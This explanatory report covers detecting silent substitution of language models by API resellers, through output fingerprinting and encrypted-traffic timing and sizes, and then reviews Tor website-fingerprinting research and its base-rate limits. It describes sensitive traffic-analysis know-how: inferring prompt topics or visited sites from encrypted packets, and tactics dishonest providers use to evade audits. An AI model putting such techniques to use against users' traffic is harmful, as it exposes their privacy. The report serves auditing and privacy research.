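# Identifying the model behind an API from its encrypted traffic, and what padding does to the method

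## Silent model substitution and what an encrypted stream reveals

Companies sell access to large language models through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request naming the model it wants and gets back text, but the customer can't see which model produced it. Someone who pays for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 could therefore be getting answers from the 70-billion-parameter version, which costs the seller much less to run. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found many cases of apparent substitution. In one, from late 2025, a reseller charged 9% more than OpenAI's own price for GPT-4o-mini, but the answers matched those of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that anyone can download.

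Silent substitution means answering requests with a model other than the advertised one, without telling the customer. Customers who buy through resellers and aggregators have no technical means of confirming which model answers, as Bruckner (2026) points out, and most of the proposed checks compare the text of the answers with known samples. The encrypted traffic may also provide evidence, because encryption hides the words of an answer but not the times, sizes and directions of the packets. Researchers have used such patterns to work out which website a user of the anonymity network Tor is visiting, and the same patterns might show which model is answering. The customer sends the request and can read the decrypted answer, while a network observer, such as an internet provider or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi, sees only the packets.

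### What a provider can substitute

Large models need a lot of memory and computing time, so a provider that bills for one but runs something cheaper keeps the difference in cost. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the likely substitutes. The crudest is a model from another family, such as a Mistral model sold as Llama. Another is a smaller model from the same family, with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, whose style is closer to the original's. A third is a fine-tuned copy, which starts from the advertised model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and is trained further on other data. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds older releases and mixture-of-experts models from the same family, which use only part of their parameters for each piece of text.

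Another possible substitute is a quantised copy of the model, which stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance eight instead of sixteen. The copy takes less memory and often runs faster, but its output is slightly different.

Whether a quantised copy counts as substitution depends partly on what the provider promised. *API-TAIL* notes that honest providers do not all serve a model in the same way. A customer reaches a deployment, which combines the model with its hardware, numerical precision, serving software and current load. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) used a text-based audit to compare providers that offered the same model. The audit flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different, which they attributed to real differences in quantisation and low-level computing code. A customer has grounds to complain about such differences if the provider promised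 full precision, but may not if it promised only a model name. Providers can also switch models for innocent reasons. Cai and colleagues mention some that reroute requests to a less busy variant when the right one is under heavy load, although the customer still gets something other than what was advertised.

A provider need not swap every request. Zhang, Zhang and Qin write the general case as a mixture:

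Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

Here P is the distribution of answers from the advertised model, R is the distribution from the substitute, and Q is the distribution the customer receives. The share of requests sent to the substitute is ε. The provider is honest if ε = 0, has replaced the model entirely if ε = 1, and is partially substituting it if ε is in between.

Substitution is harder to detect when the provider sends only a small fraction ε of requests to the substitute. Suppose that some oddity turns up in 2% of the advertised model's answers and 60% of the substitute's. With ε = 0.1, it appears in 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8% of answers, compared with 2% from an honest provider, and a patient customer could notice the difference. With ε = 0.01 the figure is 2.6%, and a hundred requests are too few to distinguish that increase from chance. The arithmetic is the same whether the oddity is in the wording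 or in the timing of packets.

ε is a fixed number in the formula, but a careful cheat would vary it. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises repeated prompts or well-known benchmark questions and sends those to the genuine model. An audit measures ε only for its own requests, so if those requests look like an audit, the measured ε may be zero while ordinary customers get the substitute.

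### Evidence from resellers and gateways

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied what they call shadow APIs, third-party services that resell proprietary models using their own credentials, get around the developers' regional restrictions, and do not disclose how they route requests. The researchers went through papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL, and found 92 projects whose code called a language model API, including 21 that called at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' addresses, which led to more projects and more addresses, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. This identified 17 services, used in 187 research papers. Some of these papers may therefore attribute their results to a model that did not produce them.

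Zhang and colleagues audited three of the 17 services, chosen for their popularity, public access and range of models. They tested eight models on each service, for a total of 24 endpoints. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a set of chosen questions and measures how far the answers are from those of each model in a reference library. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed because their answers were closest to those of a model other than the advertised one. Three more (12.5%) matched the advertised model but deviated substantially, with answers more than 1.25 times as far from the reference as the official API's.

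The 45.83% includes all mismatches, not only downgrades. In four of the eleven, the tool identified a larger or newer model from the same family as the one advertised: GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and, at two services, Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash. A reseller gains little by substituting a better model, so the tool may have confused closely related models in some of these cases, though a reseller's own costs need not follow public prices. In a fifth mismatch, the tool identified a different release from the same DeepSeek line. The other six, a quarter of the endpoints, look like the downgrades a customer would fear. They include the GPT-4o-mini case from earlier in this report and two endpoints where DeepSeek-Reasoner, which works through a problem before answering, behaved like its non-reasoning counterpart.

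The evidence is uneven even among the six. At two services, the fingerprint identified the model sold as GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, yet accuracy on a competition mathematics test was only 2 to 8 percentage points lower than through the official API. A model that small seems unlikely to do so well; Qwen2.5-7B, which is only slightly smaller, scored 3.33% on the same test. Either the fingerprint is wrong there or those services did not send every request to the same model. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4o-mini, because the fingerprint did not match, the mathematics score fell sharply, and a second statistical test on the answers also rejected a match.

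Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with substituted models. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. An error rate of 3% would produce less than one false alarm among 24 honest endpoints, so it cannot account for eleven. But the honest endpoints in that test had no reseller in the middle, and a reseller that quietly adds its own instructions to each request might shift the answers without changing the model. The researchers treat a fingerprint match as support for a model's identity, not proof, and they decline to extend the results to the 14 services they did not audit.

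Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three services, yet it answered about 37% of a set of medical licensing questions correctly, against 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. If so, customers reached the right model but didn't get the performance they paid for, and a test of identity alone would have missed the problem.

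In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied gateways, which offer models from many developers through one address and one bill. Their tool, GateScope, sends 55 questions on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, recent events and geography, with instructions to give the reasoning steps and final answer in a fixed format. It then extracts features from each reply, such as correctness, the number and length of the steps, and formatting habits. They trained one classifier per model on replies from 24 models at the developers' own APIs. The classifiers reached an average F1 score of 0.968, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. They then sent the questions to ten commercial gateways five times, collecting 275 replies for each model at each gateway.

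The classifier classified 98.18% of replies from OpenAI's own API as GPT-4o. For the gateways, the share ranged from 46.91% to 95.27%. The range for GPT-5 was wider, from 13.09% to 97.09% across the nine gateways that offered it, with three below 50%.

Partial substitution would produce shares like these, and the mixture formula gives an estimate of its extent. Genuine GPT-5 passed 97.09% of the time, but at one gateway only 48% of replies passed. If no substitute ever passed for GPT-5, then (1 − ε) × 0.9709 = 0.48 and ε is about 0.51, which would mean the gateway was sending about half of the requests to other models. This is only a rough guess, because it also assumes that nothing but substitution makes a reply fail. That is doubtful, since a gateway can also cut prompts short or change settings.

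Neither sample represents the APIs that model developers run themselves. Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded those from their search, along with documented cloud channels and routers that disclose where they send requests. Lin and colleagues used the developers' APIs as the honest baseline. Both teams assumed, without testing, that the official service was genuine. Both studies also describe the market at one point in time, and services appear and vanish. Four of the 17 shadow APIs had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

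Lin and colleagues also timed the requests, which bears on whether traffic can expose a swap. They computed the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the response time divided by its mean, expecting it to be higher when a gateway switches between models. On the mathematics questions, GPT-4o scored 0.63 at OpenAI's own API. The gateway with the fewest recognisable GPT-4o replies scored 1.10, as expected. But another gateway scored 0.92 although 93.09% of its replies passed as GPT-4o, and a third, where only 62.18% passed, scored only 0.68. Someone judging by timing alone would have suspected the second gateway and cleared the third. Lin and colleagues treat latency as a supporting signal because server load, routing and network conditions also affect it.

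But their measurements were coarse, with only one duration per request, including retries, from a single location. A streamed response provides many more measurements.

### From token to packet

Language models write in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) split the sentence "I have an itchy rash" into five tokens, one for each word. The word "tokenize", however, might split into "token" and "ize". A space normally belongs to the token after it, and punctuation marks tend to be separate tokens. The model generates one token at a time, each based on the prompt and everything it has written so far.

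This gives an answer a rhythm. If token i appears at time tᵢ, the inter-token time is

Δtᵢ = tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ

and an answer of N tokens has N − 1 of them. Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, argue that the pattern of these intervals depends on the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the hardware under it. That dependence is the whole basis for hoping that timing can give a substitute away. The time to first token, from sending the request to receiving the first token of the answer, is a separate quantity. It takes in any wait in the server's queue and the work of processing the prompt, so a long prompt or a busy hour can stretch it while the later intervals barely change.

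The text also affects the timing of tokens on servers that use speculative decoding, where a small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single pass, keeping the ones it accepts. Predictable passages therefore come out faster than surprising ones, even with the same model and machine.

This rhythm reaches the network only if the server streams the answer. According to OpenAI's *Streaming responses*, the company's API by default generates the entire output before returning it in a single HTTP response. An onlooker then learns little beyond the total size and the total delay. If the customer asks for streaming, the server uses server-sent events, keeping a single response open and writing the text into it as a series of short messages while the model produces it.

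The guide shows the joke "Why don't scientists trust atoms? Because they make up everything!" streamed as twelve pieces of text. The first three are "Why", " don't" and " scientists", with leading spaces included, and the last is an exclamation mark. A message without text comes before the twelve pieces, and an empty message comes after them.

Each piece is sent in a message that also contains other fields. Those listed in OpenAI's *Streaming events* include an identifier, a creation time and the model name, which stay the same in every message of an answer. (A dishonest reseller can put any model name there, so that field can't be relied on to reveal a substitution.) Each message is therefore much longer than its token, but by a nearly constant amount.

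Next the server encrypts the message with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". TLS makes the content unreadable, but it does little to disguise the length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, state the relation for modern TLS encryption as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. Suppose that wrapper and encryption together add 300 bytes. "Why" then leaves the server as 303 bytes, " don't" as 306 and " scientists" as 311. An onlooker cannot read a single letter but can tell that the third piece is eight characters longer than the first. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues found that many vendors' services, OpenAI's and Microsoft's among them, leaked token lengths like this.

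The record that an onlooker can keep is called a trace. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, define it as

F = {(tᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)}, for i = 1, …, n

with one entry for each of n packets: its time tᵢ counted from the start of the trace, its size sᵢ, and its direction dᵢ, outgoing or incoming. With invented times, and without the empty opening message, the trace of the joke might begin

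(0, 900, out), (0.420, 303, in), (0.440, 306, in), (0.465, 311, in), …

The request leaves at time zero. The time to first token is 420 milliseconds, and the next two gaps are 20 and 25 milliseconds. A burst is an unbroken run of packets in one direction, so the whole answer here is a single incoming burst.

Real traces are messier. A packet arrives later than its token appeared, by the network's delay plus some random variation, or jitter. Alhazbi and colleagues write the arrival time as tᵢ + l + ηᵢ, with l for the delay and ηᵢ for the jitter (they use another letter). Subtracting one arrival from the next gives

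(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) + (ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ)

A constant network delay shifts every packet equally, so it doesn't change the gaps between them. A customer on another continent can therefore see much the same gaps as one near the server, provided that the jitter is small compared with the gaps. The jitter may not be small enough for a fast model on a poor connection.

That calculation also assumes that each packet carries one token, which is often untrue. *NetEcho* (2025) describes streams that send tokens in groups, either because the server has optimised its generation or because it batches tokens, holding them back to send several together. TLS software can also regroup the data. The TLS 1.3 standard permits it to split application data across several encrypted records or merge it into one, according to a passage quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2019). When three tokens share a packet, the onlooker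 learns their combined length and roughly the sum of three intervals, but cannot detect a pause within the group.

Sizes can also mislead when the sender adds padding, meaningless bytes that make lengths less informative. TLS 1.3 supports padding, but according to the documentation for GnuTLS, a library that implements the protocol, processing time may still reveal the length. OpenAI now pads its streamed messages by default to even out their sizes, though customers can turn this off. The padding is in a separate field inside the encrypted message, so the customer can discard it after decryption, while a network observer sees only the padded size.

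## What the API customer sees and what a network observer sees

A customer who calls a language model API can decrypt the answer and time the packets as they arrive, while a network observer has only the trace of the encrypted traffic. The customer's best guess at the model can't be worse than the observer's, because the customer has the same trace and can always ignore the text. So only someone without the plaintext needs to analyse encrypted traffic. A customer who wants the timing, which the text doesn't contain, can record when each piece of decrypted text arrives.

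This argument holds only for one connection recorded in one place. An observer next to the server would measure the gaps between tokens with less jitter than a customer on another continent, and an internet provider can record thousands of customers at once.

Padding hinders only the network observer, because the customer can discard it. Batching hinders both, because even a customer who can read a group of tokens can't tell when the model produced each one.

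### Four people who might check

**A customer checking its own provider** can read everything the provider returns. In the usual arrangement, which Cai and colleagues describe, the customer sends prompts, receives text and sometimes token probabilities, and compares them with output from its own copy of the model or from a provider it trusts. It doesn't need anyone's permission to record its own requests, and if the prompts come from its users, it already has their text.

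Alhazbi and colleagues present their timing method as one that works despite encryption, but the person checking the model in their scenario is a customer who can read the answers. A reseller claims to offer its own model but secretly forwards prompts to a known commercial provider and blocks questions about the model's identity. Timing helps this customer because the reseller can filter questions more easily than it can disguise the timing of its responses, not because the traffic is encrypted.

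An employer watching its outgoing connections can be either the API customer or a network observer. It is the customer if its own software makes the calls. If an employee uses a personal account, the employer is a network observer, unless it decrypts staff traffic at a proxy, as some companies do. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists what a network observer misses. The observer can see a connection to an API but not which program opened it, and can't see traffic from laptops that have left the office network. Traffic to an aggregator goes to the same destination whichever model answers.

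Traffic analysis might fill that last gap, but Canale and Soulis are wary of it. It requires a recording point on the path and classifiers trained for each provider, and it gives only a probable answer. Because it can infer topics, they also think it comes "uncomfortably close to the content" that such a tool should leave alone.

Consent is awkward here too, since an employee can rarely refuse an employer freely. Canale and Soulis explain that under European data protection law, a company would typically rely on its legitimate interest in securing its systems instead of consent, and would have to inform staff. French law also requires firms with at least fifty employees to consult the works council before introducing staff monitoring. Canale and Soulis wrote this about software that scans laptops, but a company recording its employees' API traffic would be monitoring them as well.

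**An outside auditor with a network tap** has only the encrypted trace. To detect substitution, the auditor must know both which model the customer ordered and which one answered, but the order is inside the encrypted request. Even with a classifier that identifies an 8-billion-parameter Llama with perfect accuracy, the auditor wouldn't know whether the customer had asked for it. Unless the endpoint sells only one model, the auditor also needs the customer's records.

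A customer willing to share those records could often share the answers too, or the auditor could open an account and send its own requests. The network tap is therefore useful only in a narrow set of cases, such as a hospital that might disclose which model it ordered but not its patients' notes. Even then, an auditor monitoring a busy link might not be able to split the recording correctly into separate interactions or have labelled traces for every candidate model, both of which Pouryousef and colleagues assume.

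The auditor would need permission from the customer and from whoever runs the link. Without it, the auditor is doing what an eavesdropper does.

A customer who uses an upstream API through a reseller sees only one of the two connections involved. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the customer's encrypted session ends at the reseller's router, which opens a separate session to the provider. Between the two sessions, the router holds the request and the answer as plain text.

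Some of the upstream timing may still reach the customer. Like network delay, the reseller's own delay preserves the intervals between tokens if it is the same for every token. If the reseller regroups tokens, the customer measures a mixture of the model's behaviour and the reseller's. Upstream packet sizes are less likely to survive, because the reseller writes and encrypts its own messages.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the input tokens reported by 20 resellers with the official API's count for the same request. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 tokens too many. The customer can't tell whether a reseller added text to the prompt or just inflated the count. Someone recording the reseller's upstream connection, which the customer can't access, probably could, because 60,000 tokens of English come to roughly 240 kilobytes and would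 show in the size of the outgoing packets.

Recording the upstream connection would require the cooperation of the reseller or its hosting company, and that connection also carries other customers' requests. A customer may also have agreed to a substitution. Wu and colleagues point out that a fallback model the reseller has disclosed can be part of the service, so a difference from the official API doesn't by itself show a breach.

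### How the roles differ from those on Tor

Methods for identifying models from traffic borrow heavily from research on Tor, where the roles are different. Tor sends a user's traffic through three relays. The operator of the first, called the guard, can see who the user is but not which site they are visiting. Website fingerprinting tries to identify that site from the traffic. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) places the observer either at the guard or on the user's internet link. *Automated Website Fingerprinting through Deep Learning* (Rimmer, Preuveneers and colleagues, 2017) notes that all such work assumes an observer who can't decrypt Tor's traffic, since the contents would immediately identify the site. An API customer can decrypt its traffic, but the text it receives doesn't reliably identify the model.

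| | Website fingerprinting on Tor | API audit by the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants to hide | The user, who hides the site visited | A dishonest provider, which hides the model it runs |
| Who looks | The internet provider or the guard | The customer |
| Who controls the traffic's shape | The website and the Tor software | The provider or reseller |
| Who can generate labelled examples | The observer, by visiting sites through Tor | The customer, if it has a reference endpoint or its own copy of the model |
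| Who chooses the requests | The user | The customer |

An API auditor's biggest disadvantage is that the suspected provider shapes the traffic. On Tor, the traffic pattern comes largely from the web page, whose owner usually has no stake in whether a stranger recognises it. The user's software also has some influence. For instance, Shadbeh and colleagues describe how the user's client and the last relay divide the traffic when Tor splits it over two paths. A dishonest API provider, however, produces the entire stream and has a motive to disguise it.

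Alhazbi and colleagues assume that their reseller won't disguise its timing, because random delays would make the service worse and raise suspicion. That is plausible for a reseller passing on a commercial model that already runs at the expected speed, but less so for a provider that has replaced a large, slow model with a small, fast one. That provider can add delays until the stream matches the advertised model's pace, so the customer gets the speed it expected. A provider can't make a slow model look faster, since it can't send a token before the model has produced it, but one that substitutes to save money will seldom need to.

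The auditor's main advantage is that, as an API customer, it can choose its requests and repeat them, whereas a Tor observer has to take whatever pages the user loads. If random noise in a measured gap has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, averaging 100 independent repeats reduces it to 10/√100 = 1 millisecond. Repetition doesn't remove errors that all the repeats share, such as delay from a busy server. It can also introduce a shared error, because servers may store and reuse work on prompts they have seen before. In a study of what traffic reveals about prompts, Microsoft's researchers put extra spaces between words to avoid this.

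An auditor who chooses the prompt can also control the text, which a passive observer can't do. Alhazbi and colleagues ran six small models on the same machine and used the same prompt to make each repeat identical text. The models' timing patterns still differed, so wording could not have caused the differences.

Labelled examples are easier to get on Tor than from an API. On Tor, the observer knows which site produced a trace because it visited the site itself. An API customer can't trust the labels on traces from a provider it suspects, because the provider may have been substituting the model all along. The customer needs a reference endpoint that it trusts to run the advertised model.

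### Watching ordinary requests instead of sending tests

The main weakness of test queries is that a provider may recognise them and answer with the genuine model. Passive observation avoids this problem. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, trained a simple text classifier to spot common audit questions, such as requests to name the model or pick a random number. It recognised 98% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of real users' requests. But it caught none of the fill-in-the-blank questions about facts when given no examples of them, and 40% when given one.

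A reseller can evade tests without recognising them. Tian studied resellers that answer the first four turns of an eight-turn conversation with the genuine model and then switch to a cheaper one. Each call resends the whole conversation, so the later turns contain most of the input, and the switch saves 52–61% of the bill. An auditor who always starts a fresh conversation and asks one question would never encounter the substitute, but someone watching ordinary conversations would.

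Passive observation also collects a lot of data without sending extra requests. If a company makes 100,000 requests a day and its provider substitutes the model on 1% of them, the company receives about 1,000 substituted answers a day. A hundred test queries would return about one.

But these are arguments for watching ordinary requests, which a customer can do by reading the replies. Tian's own audit works this way, comparing a reseller's ordinary replies with the official model's replies to the same conversation. The reseller can't tell which turns are being audited. Encrypted-traffic analysis has an advantage only for someone who can't read the replies.

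Passive observation also makes changes in the traffic harder to interpret. Users ask different things at different hours, and both the prompt and the server's load affect the trace. If the pattern changes on Monday morning, the cause could be a new model or just a new kind of work, and an auditor who only watches cannot repeat Friday's requests to find out which.

A network observer can also use the trace that identifies the model to infer what users ask about, which threatens their privacy. Pouryousef and colleagues trained classifiers to sort prompts into six categories, including code generation, summarisation and mathematics, using only the packets of the response. On prompts not used in training, the classifiers were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. McDonald and Bar Or showed that an observer can also pick out conversations about a specific sensitive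 topic.

An auditor might reduce this privacy risk by storing less of each trace. In the same data, Pouryousef and colleagues found that the size of the smallest response burst barely varied within a model but took eight different values across the ten models. Storing only that size would preserve much of the evidence about the model and probably little about the prompt. However, they didn't test this as a privacy measure, and the auditor's equipment would still have to process the full trace to find the smallest burst.

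A customer that records its own traffic learns nothing new about its prompts. But if it gives the recordings to an outside auditor, it may reveal what its users asked about, even without sharing the text.

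## Website fingerprinting on Tor and its base-rate problem

Researchers have been trying to recognise websites from encrypted Tor traffic for well over a decade, so there is far more evidence about this than about recognising language models. Some early attempts exceeded 90% accuracy in the laboratory. Researchers still disagree about whether the method works on real users, partly because the pages an observer cares about usually make up a tiny share of what people visit.

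### How Tor carries a page

When someone opens a page in Tor Browser, the Tor software on their computer sets up a circuit through three volunteer-run relays, called the guard, the middle relay and the exit. The exit contacts the website. The software encrypts each message in layers, and each relay removes one, so the guard has the user's address and the exit has the website's, but neither has both. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024), in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, put the size of the network at more than 8,500 relays and 3 million daily users.

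Tor sends everything in cells of about 512 bytes and pads any message too short to fill one. Packet sizes, which give away token lengths in many API streams, therefore reveal very little on Tor. What remains is the time and direction of each cell. With +1 for a cell from the user and −1 for a cell to the user, a trace with invented times might begin

(0, +1), (0.31, −1), (0.32, +1), (0.65, −1), (0.65, −1), (0.66, −1), …

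Traffic patterns on Tor still provide information about the page being loaded. A page with sixty small images produces many requests with short incoming bursts between them, while a page with one large photograph produces few requests and a long burst.

Tor Browser uses a separate circuit for each site in the address bar. The guard can tell circuits apart, so it can separate two pages that load at the same time in different tabs. An internet provider sees only a single encrypted connection with all the circuits mixed together.

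### Recording, training and labelling

The attack starts with a list of monitored pages, the ones the observer wants to catch people visiting. The observer loads each page through Tor many times, usually with an automated browser, and records a trace each time. The repeated loads are needed because adverts change and relays vary in speed, so traces of the same page differ. The observer also records visits to thousands of other pages, as examples of traffic to ignore.

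A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, then trains on these labelled traces. When the observer records a stranger's trace, the classifier labels it as one of the monitored pages or as unmonitored. Training can require fairly few page loads. In the experiments of Shadbeh and colleagues, 70 loads per page were enough for the best classifier to catch 90% of visits, and 200 loads added only four percentage points.

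The first website fingerprinting attacks, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, targeted ordinary encrypted connections and simple proxies. Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014) report in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* that the first attempt on Tor identified only 3% of visits correctly among 775 pages, that a later one reached about 55% on the same data, and that by 2013 two teams had reported over 90% among 100 pages. These classifiers relied on features that researchers had designed by hand, such as the total number of bytes or the bytes in each burst. k-fingerprinting (2016) also took this approach, computing up to 175 such features and combining the votes of many decision trees.

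Deep Fingerprinting (2018) uses no hand-made features. It feeds the sequence of +1s and −1s, up to 5,000 cells long, to a convolutional neural network, which learns which short patterns distinguish one page from another. Deep Fingerprinting ignores timing, while Tik-Tok (2019) uses almost the same network but adds the time of each cell. Robust Fingerprinting (2023) divides the page load into slots, about 44 milliseconds long by default, and feeds its network a summary of the traffic in each slot. Shadbeh and colleagues measured the recall of these classifiers, the share of monitored visits that each one catches and names correctly, on a standard laboratory data set. Recall was 0.79 for k-fingerprinting, 0.94 for Deep Fingerprinting, 0.90 for Tik-Tok and 0.96 for Robust Fingerprinting.

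### Closed worlds, open worlds and r-precision

Many of the early accuracy figures come from closed-world tests, in which every trace belongs to a page the classifier was trained on, so it only has to pick the best match. In an open-world test, the user may visit any page, and the classifier must also recognise when a trace matches none of the pages it is meant to identify.

Juarez and colleagues trained a closed-world classifier on 100 popular sites and tested it on pages that three real people had visited in their ordinary browsing. The classifier had no "none of these" option, so it always assigned a page to the nearest match. It was wrong in 344 to 397 of 400 cases, depending on the person.

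Even a classifier that can reject a trace may give mostly false alarms if monitored visits are rare. Wang (2018) illustrates this in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* with the boy who cried wolf. Suppose the boy shouts whenever there is a wolf and on 20% of the days when there isn't. If a wolf comes once every 46 days, he shouts once for the wolf and about nine times for nothing. His recall is perfect, but only 10% of his alarms are correct.

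To calculate the same thing for websites, suppose that a user makes P visits to monitored pages and N visits to other pages. An alarm can come about in three ways:

- A true positive is a visit to a monitored page that the classifier names correctly. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of the P monitored visits with this result, which is the same as recall.
- A wrong positive is a visit to one monitored page that the classifier mistakes for another monitored page. The wrong-positive rate, WPR, is also a share of the P monitored visits.
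- A false positive is a visit to an unmonitored page that the classifier labels as monitored. The false-positive rate, FPR, is a share of the N other visits.

Precision is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms:

precision = TPR·P / (TPR·P + WPR·P + FPR·N)

Dividing the top and bottom by P, and writing r for N/P, gives

r-precision = TPR / (TPR + WPR + r·FPR)

Here r is the number of unmonitored visits for each monitored one, so the base rate is 1/(1 + r). Wrong positives need their own rate because counting them as false positives would multiply them by r and make the classifier look much worse than it is. If WPR and FPR are both 1% and r is 1,000, wrong positives add 0.01 to the formula's denominator and false positives add 10.

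In *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2020), Wang criticizes earlier studies for calculating precision from the counts in their own test sets. Those sets often held about as many monitored traces as unmonitored ones, so the studies in effect assumed that r, the ratio of unmonitored to monitored visits, was 1. In Wang's measurements, the precision of Deep Fingerprinting fell from 0.995 at r = 1 to 0.86 at r = 20 and 0.143 at r = 1,000.

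To find realistic values of r, Wang collected browsing histories from volunteers and counted a site at most once per browsing session, to imitate Tor, which does not save logins. For the 100 most popular pages, r was between 14 and 33. For 100 pages that various countries had banned, mostly file-sharing and streaming sites, r was 274, 1,896 and 2,534 in three of the four histories. It was 54,338 in the fourth, but that figure is based on a single visit. The sample is small and the volunteers used ordinary browsers, so the data support r = 1,000 only as a plausible order of magnitude for sensitive pages.

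### The dispute over realism

Low base rates would be a problem even if the laboratory error rates were right, but critics also doubt those error rates. The Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* listed shortcuts that researchers had taken, and Juarez and colleagues then tested several of them one at a time. They trained a classifier under one set of conditions and tested it under another, using the home pages of 100 popular sites.

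| What differed between training and testing | Accuracy under the same conditions | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A second page loading in the background | 77% | 8–10% |
| Tor Browser 3.5 in training, 2.4.7 in testing | 76% | 16% |
| Trained in Leuven, tested in New York | 67% | 9% |
| Trained in Singapore, tested in New York | 76% | 69% |

The last two rows suggest that distance was not the main reason accuracy fell. The machines in Singapore and New York were in the same company's data centres, while the one in Leuven was on a university network. Time alone also reduced accuracy, to below 50% in less than ten days, as the pages changed.

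Juarez and colleagues then ran an open-world test in which the observer monitored the home pages of Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter. The classifier caught 80% of the visits and had a false-positive rate of 2.6%. If the user were equally likely to visit any of 30,000 pages, only 0.4% of alarms would be correct. That is too harsh, because people visit Google far more often than a random page. In the browsing logs of 80 paid participants, the four home pages made up about 3.5% of visits, which raises the figure to 53%. For four less popular pages with a combined base rate of 0.5%, the formula gives about 13%. (The paper prints this as 0.13%, which looks like a slip for 0.13.)

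All of these traces came from automated browsers. In *Online Website Fingerprinting*, Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) used traces from real Tor users. Such traces are hard to label at the guard, which can't see where a user is going, so the researchers ran an exit relay. The exit sees the first domain name a user's circuit looks up, such as example.com, but not the particular page. To protect users, the relay replaced each name with an irreversible code, and the researchers updated their classifier as each trace arrived without storing it.

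In one week in July 2020, the relay recorded 3.9 million traces from about 671,000 websites. The classifier's accuracy was above 95% when it monitored five popular sites, below 80% with 25, and around 60% with about 100. Cherubin and colleagues concluded that the attack is probably impractical for more than a small set of sites.

The researchers also compared ways of training. A classifier trained on automated visits and tested on real ones had an average precision, a score that combines precision over all levels of recall, of only 0.03. The same method trained on real visits scored 0.52, but that was the best result from ten randomly chosen sets of five sites, and some of the other sets scored 0.05 or less. Some sites are much easier to recognise than others, but the researchers couldn't find out why because the site names were coded.

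Because Cherubin and colleagues kept no traces and destroyed their models, nobody can rerun the experiment. Jansen, who worked on it, later led the collection of GTT23, a data set that others can use. It contains 13.9 million circuits that eight exit relays recorded over 13 weeks in 2023. The circuits cover 1.14 million domains, 80% of which appear only once. The median circuit has 25 cells, enough for about 10 kilobytes of content, so most circuits probably didn't carry a complete web page. Jansen and colleagues also surveyed 28 earlier data sets and found that they consisted of automated web visits, mostly to popular home pages, and that none had realistic base rates.

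### The reply from a guard relay

Shadbeh, Wang and colleagues argue that Cherubin and colleagues made the attacker weaker than a real one would be. The attacker in their study learns from traffic at an exit relay, where all the pages of a site share one label. A real attacker can load the exact pages of interest and record the traffic at the guard, where the attack will take place.

The researchers ran a guard relay in Canada for more than a year before collecting data, since Tor only gradually gives new relays this role. The relay recorded the time and direction of each cell from real users, but no network addresses or destinations. These traces served as the open world. The researchers made the monitored visits from their own computers in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. The main experiment used 103 monitored pages, all from sites ranked below the 10,000 most popular so that real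 users would rarely visit them. The data set has over 800,000 traces, but only about 112,000 came from real users.

The researchers discarded every circuit with fewer than 200 cells. This removed the great majority, which is consistent with GTT23, where circuits also tend to be short. An attacker could apply the same filter, because even the smallest monitored page needed about 300 cells. Keeping the short circuits would have made the classifiers look better than they are. With the filter, r counts only other substantial page loads, not every circuit that a user opens.

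In the main test, the classifiers were trained on monitored pages loaded by the Australian computer and had to recognise the same pages loaded by the Canadian one. Deep Fingerprinting had a recall of 0.922 and a precision of 0.956 at r = 10 (ten unmonitored visits for each monitored one). Without the guard's ability to separate circuits, it did almost as well, with a recall of 0.905 and a precision of 0.936, so an internet provider might get similar results.

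The other classifiers did worse, and two of them failed almost completely:

| Classifier | Uses timing? | Recall, trained and tested on both computers | Recall, trained in Australia and tested in Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-fingerprinting | Yes | 0.915 | 0.307 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | No | 0.966 | 0.922 |
| Tik-Tok | Yes | 0.948 | 0.844 |
| Robust Fingerprinting | Yes | 0.968 | 0.031 |
| Holmes (2024) | Yes | 0.956 | 0.004 |

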